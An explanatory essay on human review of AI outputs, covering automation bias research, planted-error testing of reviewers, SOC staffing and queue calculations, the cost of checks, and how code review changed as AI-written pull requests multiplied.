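In his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, and others required officials to have discretion or contribute meaningfully.

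According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations don't reliably help. Green argues that the policies still make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that official gets the blame, even though managers chose the algorithm and a vendor built it.

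Green proposed that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and reject it. He did not conclude that governments should remove the people who oversee algorithms. His argument concerned governments, but it also applies to a company that tells its customers it keeps a human in the loop.

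One reply is that oversight fails when companies organise it badly, and that a trained reviewer with a sensible task and the authority to overrule the system would do much better. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose imply something similar. The experiments support parts of this reply.

Officials can't correct an algorithm's errors without the power to overrule it, but that power doesn't help them notice the errors. The radiologists and programmers were free to reject any output, and many still accepted wrong ones.

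The evidence on training and experience is mixed. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but they differ from the public in many ways besides training. Experience helped the radiologists, though not enough. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with language models improved people's judgements. None of these studies randomly assigned people to training, so they can't show what a course for reviewers would achieve.

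The case for task design is stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A company can make rejecting an output as quick as approving it. Some approval screens instead require a written reason only from reviewers who disagree.

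Automation bias may also depend on how realistic the work is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four studies that did not find it, experts did tasks from their own field, whereas many of the other nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions misled them badly.

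Another design lets the AI system withhold an answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making treatment decisions. In cases where the AI system was wrong, the clinicians were right 62% of the time alone, 50% with the system's output and 55% when the system could abstain. The estimates are imprecise, and abstaining also increased false negatives. In a SOC, an analyst might treat a missing verdict as a sign that nothing is wrong, so the screen should state that the tool has not cleared the alert.

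Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong, since reviewers in these experiments caught some errors and did better under some conditions. But none of the changes brought them close to catching every error. Green is therefore still right to demand evidence, and a company should measure how many errors its own reviewers catch before relying on them.

### Planting known errors

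A SOC can test its reviewers by secretly adding old or simulated attacks to the alerts they check. If an analyst finds 35 of 50 planted attacks, her estimated hit rate is 70%, and the true rate probably lies between 56% and 81%. The SOC can't get this estimate from real attacks, because it doesn't know how many were missed.

Airports have for years tested screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. The airport gets a record of each screener's performance, and the screener gets practice and feedback on threats that rarely appear in real luggage.

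Planting attacks can also counteract the effect of rarity. Adding 18 attacks to the 1,784 closed alerts would raise the share of attacks from 0.1% to 1.1%. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of simulated baggage screening with many targets and full feedback. Afterward, the volunteers remained more willing to report targets when targets were rare and they got no feedback. A later experiment found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

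Rarity mainly shifts reviewers' criterion for flagging, so if the method makes them more willing to flag, they will also raise more false flags. In the invented SOC, reviewers who returned from the reluctant criterion to the earlier one would catch about half an attack more per day and raise 71 more false flags.

A good score on planted threats also doesn't guarantee that people will catch real ones. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, even though US screeners were already using threat image projection. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so they don't directly contradict the X-ray scores. But they show why a company should test the entire process as well as the person at the screen.

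Planted errors must resemble the errors the AI system makes. If every planted alert is an obvious attack from last year, analysts may score well and still miss subtle attacks. The security operations center also needs a hidden label on each planted alert so that nobody disconnects a real machine because of it. In code review, the label must prevent anyone from merging a planted flaw. With that protection, planted flaws could show whether a reviewer who approves most changes without comment is reading them.

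Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux operating system banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after its researchers submitted deliberately flawed changes without telling the maintainers.

### Deciding before seeing the AI system's answer

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI system's answer can't simply adopt that answer. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which recording a judgement first reduced over-reliance. This practice also gives the company two independent judgements to compare, which the university SOC lacked.

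People can still change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing an AI system's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched to the AI system's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

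Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments. The rate would be higher as a share of only the cases in which the expert was right and the AI system was wrong, which are the only ones where this kind of error is possible. The result doesn't show how much deciding first helped, because that would require a comparison with experts who saw the AI estimate from the start.

Tufano and colleagues suggest a similar order for code review, in which reviewers see the AI system's comments only after submitting their own. They did not test this order, but their figures allow an estimate of its effect. If people find 50% of the flaws, GPT-4 finds 42%, and the two miss flaws independently, they would find 71% together. The real gain would probably be smaller, because flaws that are hard for a person to find may also be hard for a model.

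The main disadvantage is time. Benk and Miller tested a related design that gave participants tools to explore the evidence but no recommendation. These participants' criterion stayed close to that of people working without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received a plain recommendation, and their overall accuracy was no better. A SOC could therefore limit the method to alerts where a mistake would be serious, plus a random sample of the rest to keep measuring how often analysts and the tool disagree.

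### Adjusting the work to the reviewer's load

Most systems choose which outputs a person should check based only on the risk of each output. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose that these systems also account for how busy the reviewer is. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors the security of nearly a thousand connected devices while helping to run the combat system.

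Their proposed software estimates the technician's load from data the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels or a torpedo in the water would count as high load. The software then chooses one of four actions for each alert:

- handle the alert automatically and keep a record;
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI system's reasoning;
- ask the technician to check all of the reasoning;
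- send the alert to experts on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

As the technician's load rises, the software passes on fewer low-value alerts. A separate estimate measures how exposed the submarine is to attack, mainly from its open communication links. When exposure is high, the software passes on more alerts, even if the technician is busy.

Conklin and colleagues did not test any of this on people. They describe the load thresholds as candidate rules that need calibration. Their central claim is that such data can predict when people review less well, and they call this "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

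Other research gives the idea some support. In a 2016 study of threat image projection records from an Australian airport, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found that screeners' detection declined over a shift when bags arrived quickly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that if software handles more alerts whenever people are busy, people may learn to approve its decisions without thinking. Their design would therefore keep every automatically handled alert for a later audit and regularly require a person to review some of them.

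An attacker might exploit the load estimate as well. The paper warns that attackers could influence alert volume, yet it uses alert volume to help estimate the technician's capacity. An ordinary SOC has no depth gauge or torpedo warning, so the length of the alert queue would be an obvious measure of load. An intruder could then trigger hundreds of harmless alerts so that the software sends fewer of the others to an analyst. It would be safer to call in more analysts when alerts suddenly surge, and never to reduce scrutiny of alerts about administrator accounts or other critical systems because the queue is long.

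## How much staff time does checking need, and which outputs should come first?

In the invented SOC, six analysts a day investigate the alerts that the AI tool escalates, and checking every alert it closes would take about 15 more. Few companies would pay for that, so a manager has to choose which outputs people check.

### Staffing the invented SOC

Every figure in this table is an assumption.

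| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 216 escalated, 1,784 closed |
| Time to investigate an escalated alert | 10 minutes |
| Time to check a closed alert | 3 minutes |
| Time each analyst has for alerts | 6 hours a day |
| Cost of an analyst's time | $60 an hour |
| Missed attacks a reviewer catches | 70% |
| Harmless alerts a reviewer wrongly flags | 5% |

Investigating 216 escalations at 10 minutes each takes 36 hours, which is a full day's work for six analysts. Checking 1,784 closed alerts at three minutes each takes about 89 hours, which is a day's work for 15 more. The reviewers would also raise about 89 false flags a day, and investigating those at 10 minutes each would occupy another two or three analysts.

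These numbers count the analysts at work on a given day. Someone who works 220 days a year covers only 60% of the days in a SOC that never closes. The SOC therefore needs about ten employees to have six analysts at work each day, and about 35 to have 21.

Time per alert is the hardest input to estimate. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues built an economic model of AI in a SOC in *From Hype to ROI* (2026). They found that published figures mostly measure elapsed time, which can include waiting, rather than work, so they assumed, from their own experience, 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for medium and 60 for high. Their mix of alerts averages about 20 minutes per alert, and at that rate the invented SOC would need 12 analysts for its escalations alone. In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a high-severity alert.

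A quick first look can take far less time. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a SOC where one analyst could inspect 60 alerts in 15 minutes. At this stage, the analyst decided only how serious an alert was and whether it needed a detailed inspection.

An AI assistant can shorten an investigation, but only if it is right often enough. In Casoria and colleagues' model, an analyst who gets a correct answer needs a fraction η of the usual time, including the time spent checking it. After a wrong answer, the analyst redoes the whole task and has also lost a further fraction β. If the assistant is right with probability E, the average time per task, as a share of the time without it, is

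E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β).

The main scenario sets both η and β at 0.75, which simplifies the formula to 1.75 − E. An assistant that is right 92% of the time then saves 17% of the analyst's time, and one that is right 75% of the time saves none. The formula assumes that analysts notice every wrong answer, but the experiments on automation bias show that they don't.

### How the loss of one analyst affects the queue

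Eight analysts have 48 hours a day for alerts, so 36 hours of escalations keep them busy 75% of the time. Seven analysts would be busy 86% of the time, and six would be busy all the time.

The simplest queue model shows why these differences matter. Let ρ be the share of time the team is busy. In a stable queue, the number of alerts rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n, which makes n + 1 alerts ρ times as likely as n. The chance of having exactly n alerts is then (1 − ρ) × ρⁿ, and the average number waiting or in work is

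ρ ÷ (1 − ρ).

| Analysts | Share of time busy | Average number of alerts waiting or in work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 3 |
| 7 | 86% | 6 |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With five analysts, the backlog would grow by 36 alerts a day even if alerts arrived evenly. Six analysts would have just enough time in that case, but alerts don't arrive evenly, and time lost when the queue is empty can't be used later when it is full.

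The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly, and that every alert stays in the queue until someone handles it. It also treats the team as one very fast analyst, which makes its totals too low. Eight analysts who are busy 75% of the time are handling six alerts on average, already more than the model's total of three. If the analysts are modeled separately, about 1.1 alerts are waiting with eight analysts and 3.7 with seven, in addition to the six being handled, so losing one of the eight more than triples the number waiting. Attacks can lengthen the queue further, because a single intrusion may set off many alerts at once.

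Some SOCs have operated with almost no slack. One that Shah and colleagues studied with the US Army Research Laboratory normally received 1,919 alerts an hour and had enough analysts to inspect 1,920. At that load, the simplest queueing formula gives an average queue of 1,919 alerts. The queue would be about half as long if every inspection took the same time, which was roughly true there. The SOC could call in up to ten extra analysts in any hour, within a fixed budget, and the laboratory considered an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable.

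Headcount is also an incomplete measure of review capacity. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) estimated one organisation's capacity for fixing software vulnerabilities from the dates each case opened and closed. The effective number of staff stayed near 110, while completed cases fell from about 33 a day to about 14. A SOC manager should therefore track completed checks as well as headcount.

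### How real SOCs compare

Surveys suggest that many SOCs would not have enough staff for even the first part of the example. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and had seven people to manage them. They investigated 37% of the alerts.

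That is about 1,600 alerts a day, or 229 per person. If each person spent six hours a day on alerts, they would have about a minute and a half for each one. If each alert took 10 minutes, the work would require about 45 analysts. Either most investigations are very short or software does much of the work. Crogl, which commissioned the survey, sells an AI platform to SOCs and benefits if their workload looks unmanageable.

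The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, published a similar calculation in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored. The paper estimates that 4,500 alerts a day at 10 minutes each would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks, or 125 if each analyst spends six hours a day on alerts. Both figures assume that a person examines every alert, so they don't apply to a SOC whose software filters alerts first.

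According to SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025), a typical SOC has ten full-time staff and operates around the clock. If each person works 220 days a year, an average of six are working each day. Six analysts would be just enough to handle the invented SOC's escalations if they did nothing else, but these teams also respond to incidents and look for new threats.

Measured data from one site show a much larger gap. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre, the source of the 0.01% attack rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite. The centre's nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Spending three minutes on each alert would take 200 analysts on even the quietest day. The centre gives outside researchers open access to much of its network, so a company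 with a closed network might receive far fewer alerts.

By contrast, Casoria and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median organisation received only about 100 alerts a day. They found no standard benchmark for alert volume. The counts probably differ partly because some SOCs count every raw alert and others count only those left after filtering. Managers should therefore base the calculation on their own SOC's numbers, but many may not have them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 79% of respondents to a newer SANS survey used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

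### What a sample of closed alerts can show

Checking a random 5% of the closed alerts means opening about 89 a day, which takes one analyst four and a half hours. The tool misses two attacks a day. Each has a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the reviewer catches 70% of those that are, so the SOC finds 2 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.07 missed attacks a day, or about one every 14 days out of the 28 missed in that time.

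So a small sample does little to stop attacks, but it helps measure how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the SOC wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures are mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To make its claim with 95% confidence, the SOC needs 3,000 random checks with no errors, which takes 34 days at 89 checks a day.

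The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the SOC needs about 4,300 checks with no errors found, which takes 48 days. If the checks turn up one error, even a perfect reviewer needs about 4,700 checks to support the same claim. In the invented SOC, the claim would be false anyway, because the tool's true error rate on closures is 0.11%.

A low average error rate can also hide a higher rate for some kinds of alert. If only 50 of the 3,000 clean checks involved administrator accounts, the SOC can claim only that the error rate for those accounts is below about 6%. It can sample such alerts more heavily, provided it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate. It also has to start counting again when the vendor changes the AI model, since the old checks are weak evidence about the new version.

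Sampling automatically handled alerts is an old idea. *APHRODITE*, a paper on reducing false alarms, describes an earlier alert classifier that regularly sent an analyst a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise have handled itself. This was meant to keep the classifier stable over time.

### When a check pays for itself

Reviewing an output is worth the money when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × avoidable loss > cost of the review.

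The avoidable loss is the cost of an error that nobody catches minus the cost of the same error when the reviewer catches it. It is smaller than the total damage if an attacker has already copied some data before the review, or if another safeguard would have stopped the attack.

In the invented SOC, the chance that a closed alert is a missed attack is 2 in 1,784, or about 0.11%. A three-minute check costs $3. Each check also has about a 5% chance of producing a false flag, which costs $10 to investigate, so false flags add $0.50. The break-even loss is

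$3.50 ÷ (0.00112 × 0.7) ≈ $4,500.

Checking every closed alert therefore saves the company money if the average missed attack causes more than about $4,500 in avoidable losses. The assumed wage is realistic for the United States, where Casoria and colleagues put the cost of an entry-level analyst at $59.40 an hour, including benefits. More experienced analysts cost $78 to $101 an hour.

Most missed attacks don't become breaches, so whether it is worth spending $4,500 to find one depends on how often they do. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average breach in 2024 cost $4.88 million. If one missed attack in 1,000 led to a breach at that cost, the expected loss per missed attack would be about $4,900, slightly more than the cost of the checks. If one in 5,000 did, the expected loss would be under $1,000, and the checks would cost more than they saved. A company is unlikely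 to have had enough breaches to tell which rate applies to it.

The break-even loss also depends heavily on how common attacks are. At the 0.01% rate that Yang and colleagues measured, the same tool would miss one attack every 50 days. The checks would cost almost as much as before but catch far fewer attacks, so the break-even loss would rise to about $450,000.

That comparison depends on what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues counted only attacks that compromised a system or caused damage. At least 27% of the alerts involved attempts that failed. A company that also counts failed attempts will find more errors, but with a smaller average loss. Multiplying that higher error rate by the average loss from successful attacks alone would greatly exaggerate the value of checking.

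### Why a company may still not do it

Checking every closed alert in the hypothetical SOC costs about $6,200 a day, or $2.3 million a year. That cost is certain and appears in the budget, while nobody sees the breaches that the checks prevent. If some of the loss from a breach also falls on customers whose data an intruder steals, a company that counts only its own losses will check less than its customers would want.

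The company might also get more protection by spending the money elsewhere. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that some features of network alert rules cause a lot of unnecessary work. For example, some rules don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and others raise the same alert repeatedly. One SOC reduced its workload without losing coverage by designing better rules. Yang and colleagues compared 11 successful attacks with the centre's network alerts. Four could not be detected from those alerts, so even a perfect review would have missed them.

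More checking can let attacks through if reviewers can dismiss alerts that the system has correctly flagged. In a mathematical model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), increasing review capacity from 12% to 100% of alerts lowered the final false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%. It also lowered the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the model assumes that analysts recognise only 90% of the attacks they review. This risk applies only to escalated alerts, because the tool has already dismissed any attacks among the closed ones.

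Casoria and colleagues also estimated how many breaches a company could afford if an accurate AI system did the work without individual review. At $10.22 million per breach, the U.S. average they cite, the savings would cover about one extra breach every seven years. A SOC can't easily test whether its tool stays within that rate, since several years without a known breach would be weak evidence.

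### Which outputs to check first

When reviewers can't check everything, they can use the same rule to order the outputs, starting with those that have the largest expected saving per minute of review. All the figures in this table are invented, and they ignore the cost of false flags.

| Output | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Avoidable loss | Review time | Expected saving per minute |
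|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to delete live data | 1% | 95% | $200,000 | 2 minutes | $950 |
| Closed alert about an administrator account | 0.5% | 70% | $50,000 | 5 minutes | $35 |
| Change to login code | 3% | 50% | $50,000 | 30 minutes | $25 |
| Ordinary closed alert | 0.11% | 70% | $5,000 | 3 minutes | $1.30 |
| Internal summary of blocked spam | 20% | 80% | $20 | 4 minutes | $0.80 |

The spam summary is the most likely to be wrong but comes last, because an error in it does little harm. At $60 an hour, a minute of review costs $1, so the summary isn't worth checking.

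Most companies can't estimate these figures for every output, but they can sort outputs into groups. Any checks that the law requires come first, whatever the expected saving. After those, a reasonable order is:

1. Actions that the company can't undo and that could cause a large loss, such as deleting data. A person should approve these before they take effect.
2. Outputs that could cause a large loss if nobody corrects them soon, such as a closed alert about an administrator account. A person should check these within minutes or hours.
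3. Types of output that the AI system often gets wrong or has rarely handled before.
4. A random sample of everything else.

Within each group, reviewers should start with the outputs that are easiest to check, as long as they keep time for important ones that take longer. Cloudflare similarly sorts code changes into risk tiers. The random sample matters even if the other groups seem more urgent, because it can reveal outputs that the company has put in the wrong group. It also prevents an attacker who learns the order from finding a type of alert that nobody ever checks.

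The third group may be large. In the data that *SherAgent* describes, more than half of the alerts had never occurred before, so analysts had no earlier case to guide them.

Many SOCs already use a simpler order, by severity. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts skim alerts by severity, rely too much on their tools' severity scores, and suppress whole categories of alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested how well severity works as a ranking. They had software rank the alerts so that analysts could start with the riskiest and continue until they ran out of time.

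Their method combines severity with four other signs of risk: many alerts on the same machine or account within a short time, several types of alert there, a rare type of alert, and alerts that don't recur at regular intervals. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in a day could indicate malware.

Uetz and colleagues measured each ranking by the chance that it places a random true alert above a random false one. A random order would score 0.5. Across eight datasets, ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72 and the combined method averaged 0.92.

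We can roughly estimate what this could mean for the invented SOC by assuming that the risk scores of attacks and harmless alerts follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose one or two analysts check the 178 highest-ranked closed alerts each day (10% of the total), which takes about nine hours.

| How the SOC chooses 178 closed alerts | Missed attacks among them | Missed attacks the reviewers catch |
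|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 a day | 0.14 a day |
| By severity | 0.6 a day | 0.5 a day |
| By the combined method | 1.5 a day | 1.1 a day |

Checking all 1,784 alerts would catch 1.4 attacks a day, so a good ranking could provide about three-quarters of the benefit for a tenth of the work. The real gain would probably be smaller. The AI tool has already closed these alerts, so the attacks among them may be the ones that look most harmless, and the ranking may rely on the same signs that led the tool to close them. Most of the test data also came from artificial networks, and the attack in the company data was simulated.

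Uetz and colleagues assumed that every alert takes the same time to check, because they knew of no accepted way to predict checking time. A SOC that could predict it could rank alerts by expected saving per minute as well as by risk. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the length of the AI system's written reasoning, which they say predicts how long a person needs to review it. That might work for reviewers who read the reasoning, but an analyst who checks the logs directly could spend 20 minutes on a verdict with a one-line explanation.

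## What happens to human review when AI output outgrows the reviewers?

When AI tools multiply the work that needs checking, a company can add reviewers, let the queue grow, check each item less closely, or let some items through without a human check. Code review has the best records of which of these happens, because code hosting platforms record who reviewed each pull request, when, and whether they commented.

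### One company's order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and put no limit on how much its developers could use AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

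The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Without that adjustment, the estimate could include changes that had other causes, such as a busy season. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, her output grows by 50% and theirs by 20%. The estimated effect of AI is then a 25% increase (1.5 ÷ 1.2).

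This comparison works only if the output of developers who adopted AI would otherwise have changed as their colleagues' did. Their output showed no upward trend before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But they chose when to start, and some may have made other changes to how they worked in the same month.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. He et al. attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and rose further as they kept using it. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, neither significant at the 5% level, so its size is uncertain. Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

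The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers also had more to read in each request.

### Twice the load per reviewer

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%.

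These percentages understate how much code was merged without a human check, because the number of pull requests was growing too. The table applies them to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

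People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, an increase only slightly larger than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. This suggests that each person's capacity for close review barely changed, and that most of the extra work was approved without comment or received no human review.

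A reviewer can approve a change without comment and still have reviewed it carefully. They may have found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the only problem.

Reviewers also didn't give AI-written code a lighter review. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those the company labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

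This company avoided the endless backlog of the queue model because changes could leave the queue without a close review. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours, but waiting times then fell. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak and still took at least 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. A manager who watched only the overall waiting time would have thought the reviewers had caught up.

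The careful comparison between developers covers only how much code they produced. There was no similar company without AI to compare the review figures with. Managers were also introducing AI reviewers and, late in the period, automatic approval, so they might have cut back on human review even if reviewers had been able to keep up.

### Would more reverts reveal security flaws?

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier pull request, fell slightly. If weaker review had let many more faulty changes through, that share would probably have risen.

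He and colleagues also checked how often developers opened a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week of merging a change. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored changes than after others. But the same developers opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers put the remaining difference at 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

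These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the unreviewed changes had often crashed the product, someone would have noticed and undone them. But a smaller increase in errors could have gone unnoticed. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and without the company's bug tracker the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old errors or new ones. The test for later fixes is also imprecise, because the developer who made a change opened a bug fix within a week about 45% of the time.

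Reverts would probably not reveal an increase in security flaws, because developers can't undo a flaw they haven't noticed. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes and later reverts 200 of them. Weaker review then triples the number of changes with a security flaw, from 20 to 60. If developers discover one flaw in ten during the study and revert half of those changes, total reverts rise from 200 to 202, which is too small an increase to notice in a chart.

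A better test would have security specialists examine a random sample of merged changes without knowing how much review each had received. They could then compare the flaws in changes that reviewers commented on, changes approved without comment, and changes that no human reviewed. The comparison would have to match changes by size and risk, because developers probably send simpler changes through with less review.

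### What reviewers say about the extra work

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at a large multinational software company how AI had changed their work. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The 2,590 responses they analysed came from about 9% of those invited, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

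Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI reviewers now dealt with small errors. Others made the shift because they no longer had time to read every line. This could be risky for security if the AI reviewer overlooks a flaw such as a missing permission check, which may be a single line in a well-designed change.

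Respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools became common also compared their experiences then and now.

| Problem during review | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain part of it | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

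Descriptions had improved, perhaps because AI tools write them easily. But 56% of respondents found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, while 22% found it easier, and 56% felt more mentally drained by reviewing. One interviewee said of colleagues under pressure to deliver that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

Reviewers also can no longer rely on a colleague's track record to decide how closely to read code. One interviewee used to read code less closely if it came from a colleague whose work was usually right. Now he can't tell how much of the code the colleague wrote or even read, so he feels he should examine everything as closely as an intern's work. A team could therefore face more review work even if the number of pull requests stayed the same.

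Using AI to review code did not clearly make it easier to keep up. Of all respondents, 82% had used it themselves, and most of those asked said it had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. But Newman and colleagues found that none of their measures of AI review was linked to less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

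This doesn't show that AI review makes things worse, because overloaded reviewers have the strongest reason to try it, and some might have fallen even further behind without it. But AI comments create work. In the survey, 54% said the AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said the comments were difficult or slow to verify at least half the time.

### Moving the work back to the author

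Newman and colleagues also asked which remedies, apart from AI review itself, had helped most. Each respondent could choose two.

| Remedy | Used it or saw it used | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
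| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

Three of these remedies require more work from the author, who can often explain or correct a change faster than someone unfamiliar with it. If authors have to run an AI reviewer and deal with its comments before submitting, the human reviewer also doesn't have to sort the useful comments from the useless ones. But self-review isn't an independent check. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether any of the remedies helps people catch more flaws.

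Reviewers elsewhere are already setting conditions of this kind. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Since AI-authored pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had more pull requests to review. Two-thirds wanted AI-authored changes to pass automated tests before review. Many said they were likely to postpone or skip a review if the AI-generated description was vague (64.9%) or if the change was very large and not divided into clear parts (51.0%).

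The survey also asked whether people would accept a change without more explanation if it had passed its tests. For code that reorganises a program without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's version and 19.7% an AI system's. Part of this gap may come from the wording and order of the questions. For security-sensitive code, such as login checks, only 8.4% were likely to accept a person's version and 5.4% an AI system's.

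Reviewing appears much stricter in these answers than in the records from He and colleagues' study, where people silently approved about half of all pull requests. The two groups are different, and many of the silent approvals may have been for harmless changes. Still, a company that wants to know how carefully its login code is reviewed should check its review records as well as ask its reviewers.

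### Conflicting evidence from open-source projects

In open-source projects, anyone can read the code and propose changes, called pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with and without an AI agent in the same projects over the same period.

| Pull requests with no human review or comment except the author's | With an AI agent | Without one |
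|---|---|---|
| Merged | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Closed without merging | 59.9% | 25.5% |

Newcomers who used AI received the least scrutiny. The study's counts imply that 87% of their merged changes had no outside review or comment, compared with 61% for the contributors who had written the most existing code. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy tasks, which need less review, but did not test this.

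*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a very different trend in another collection of open-source projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. The earlier study also used 2025 data, so it may have captured an early period when people merged AI code too readily.

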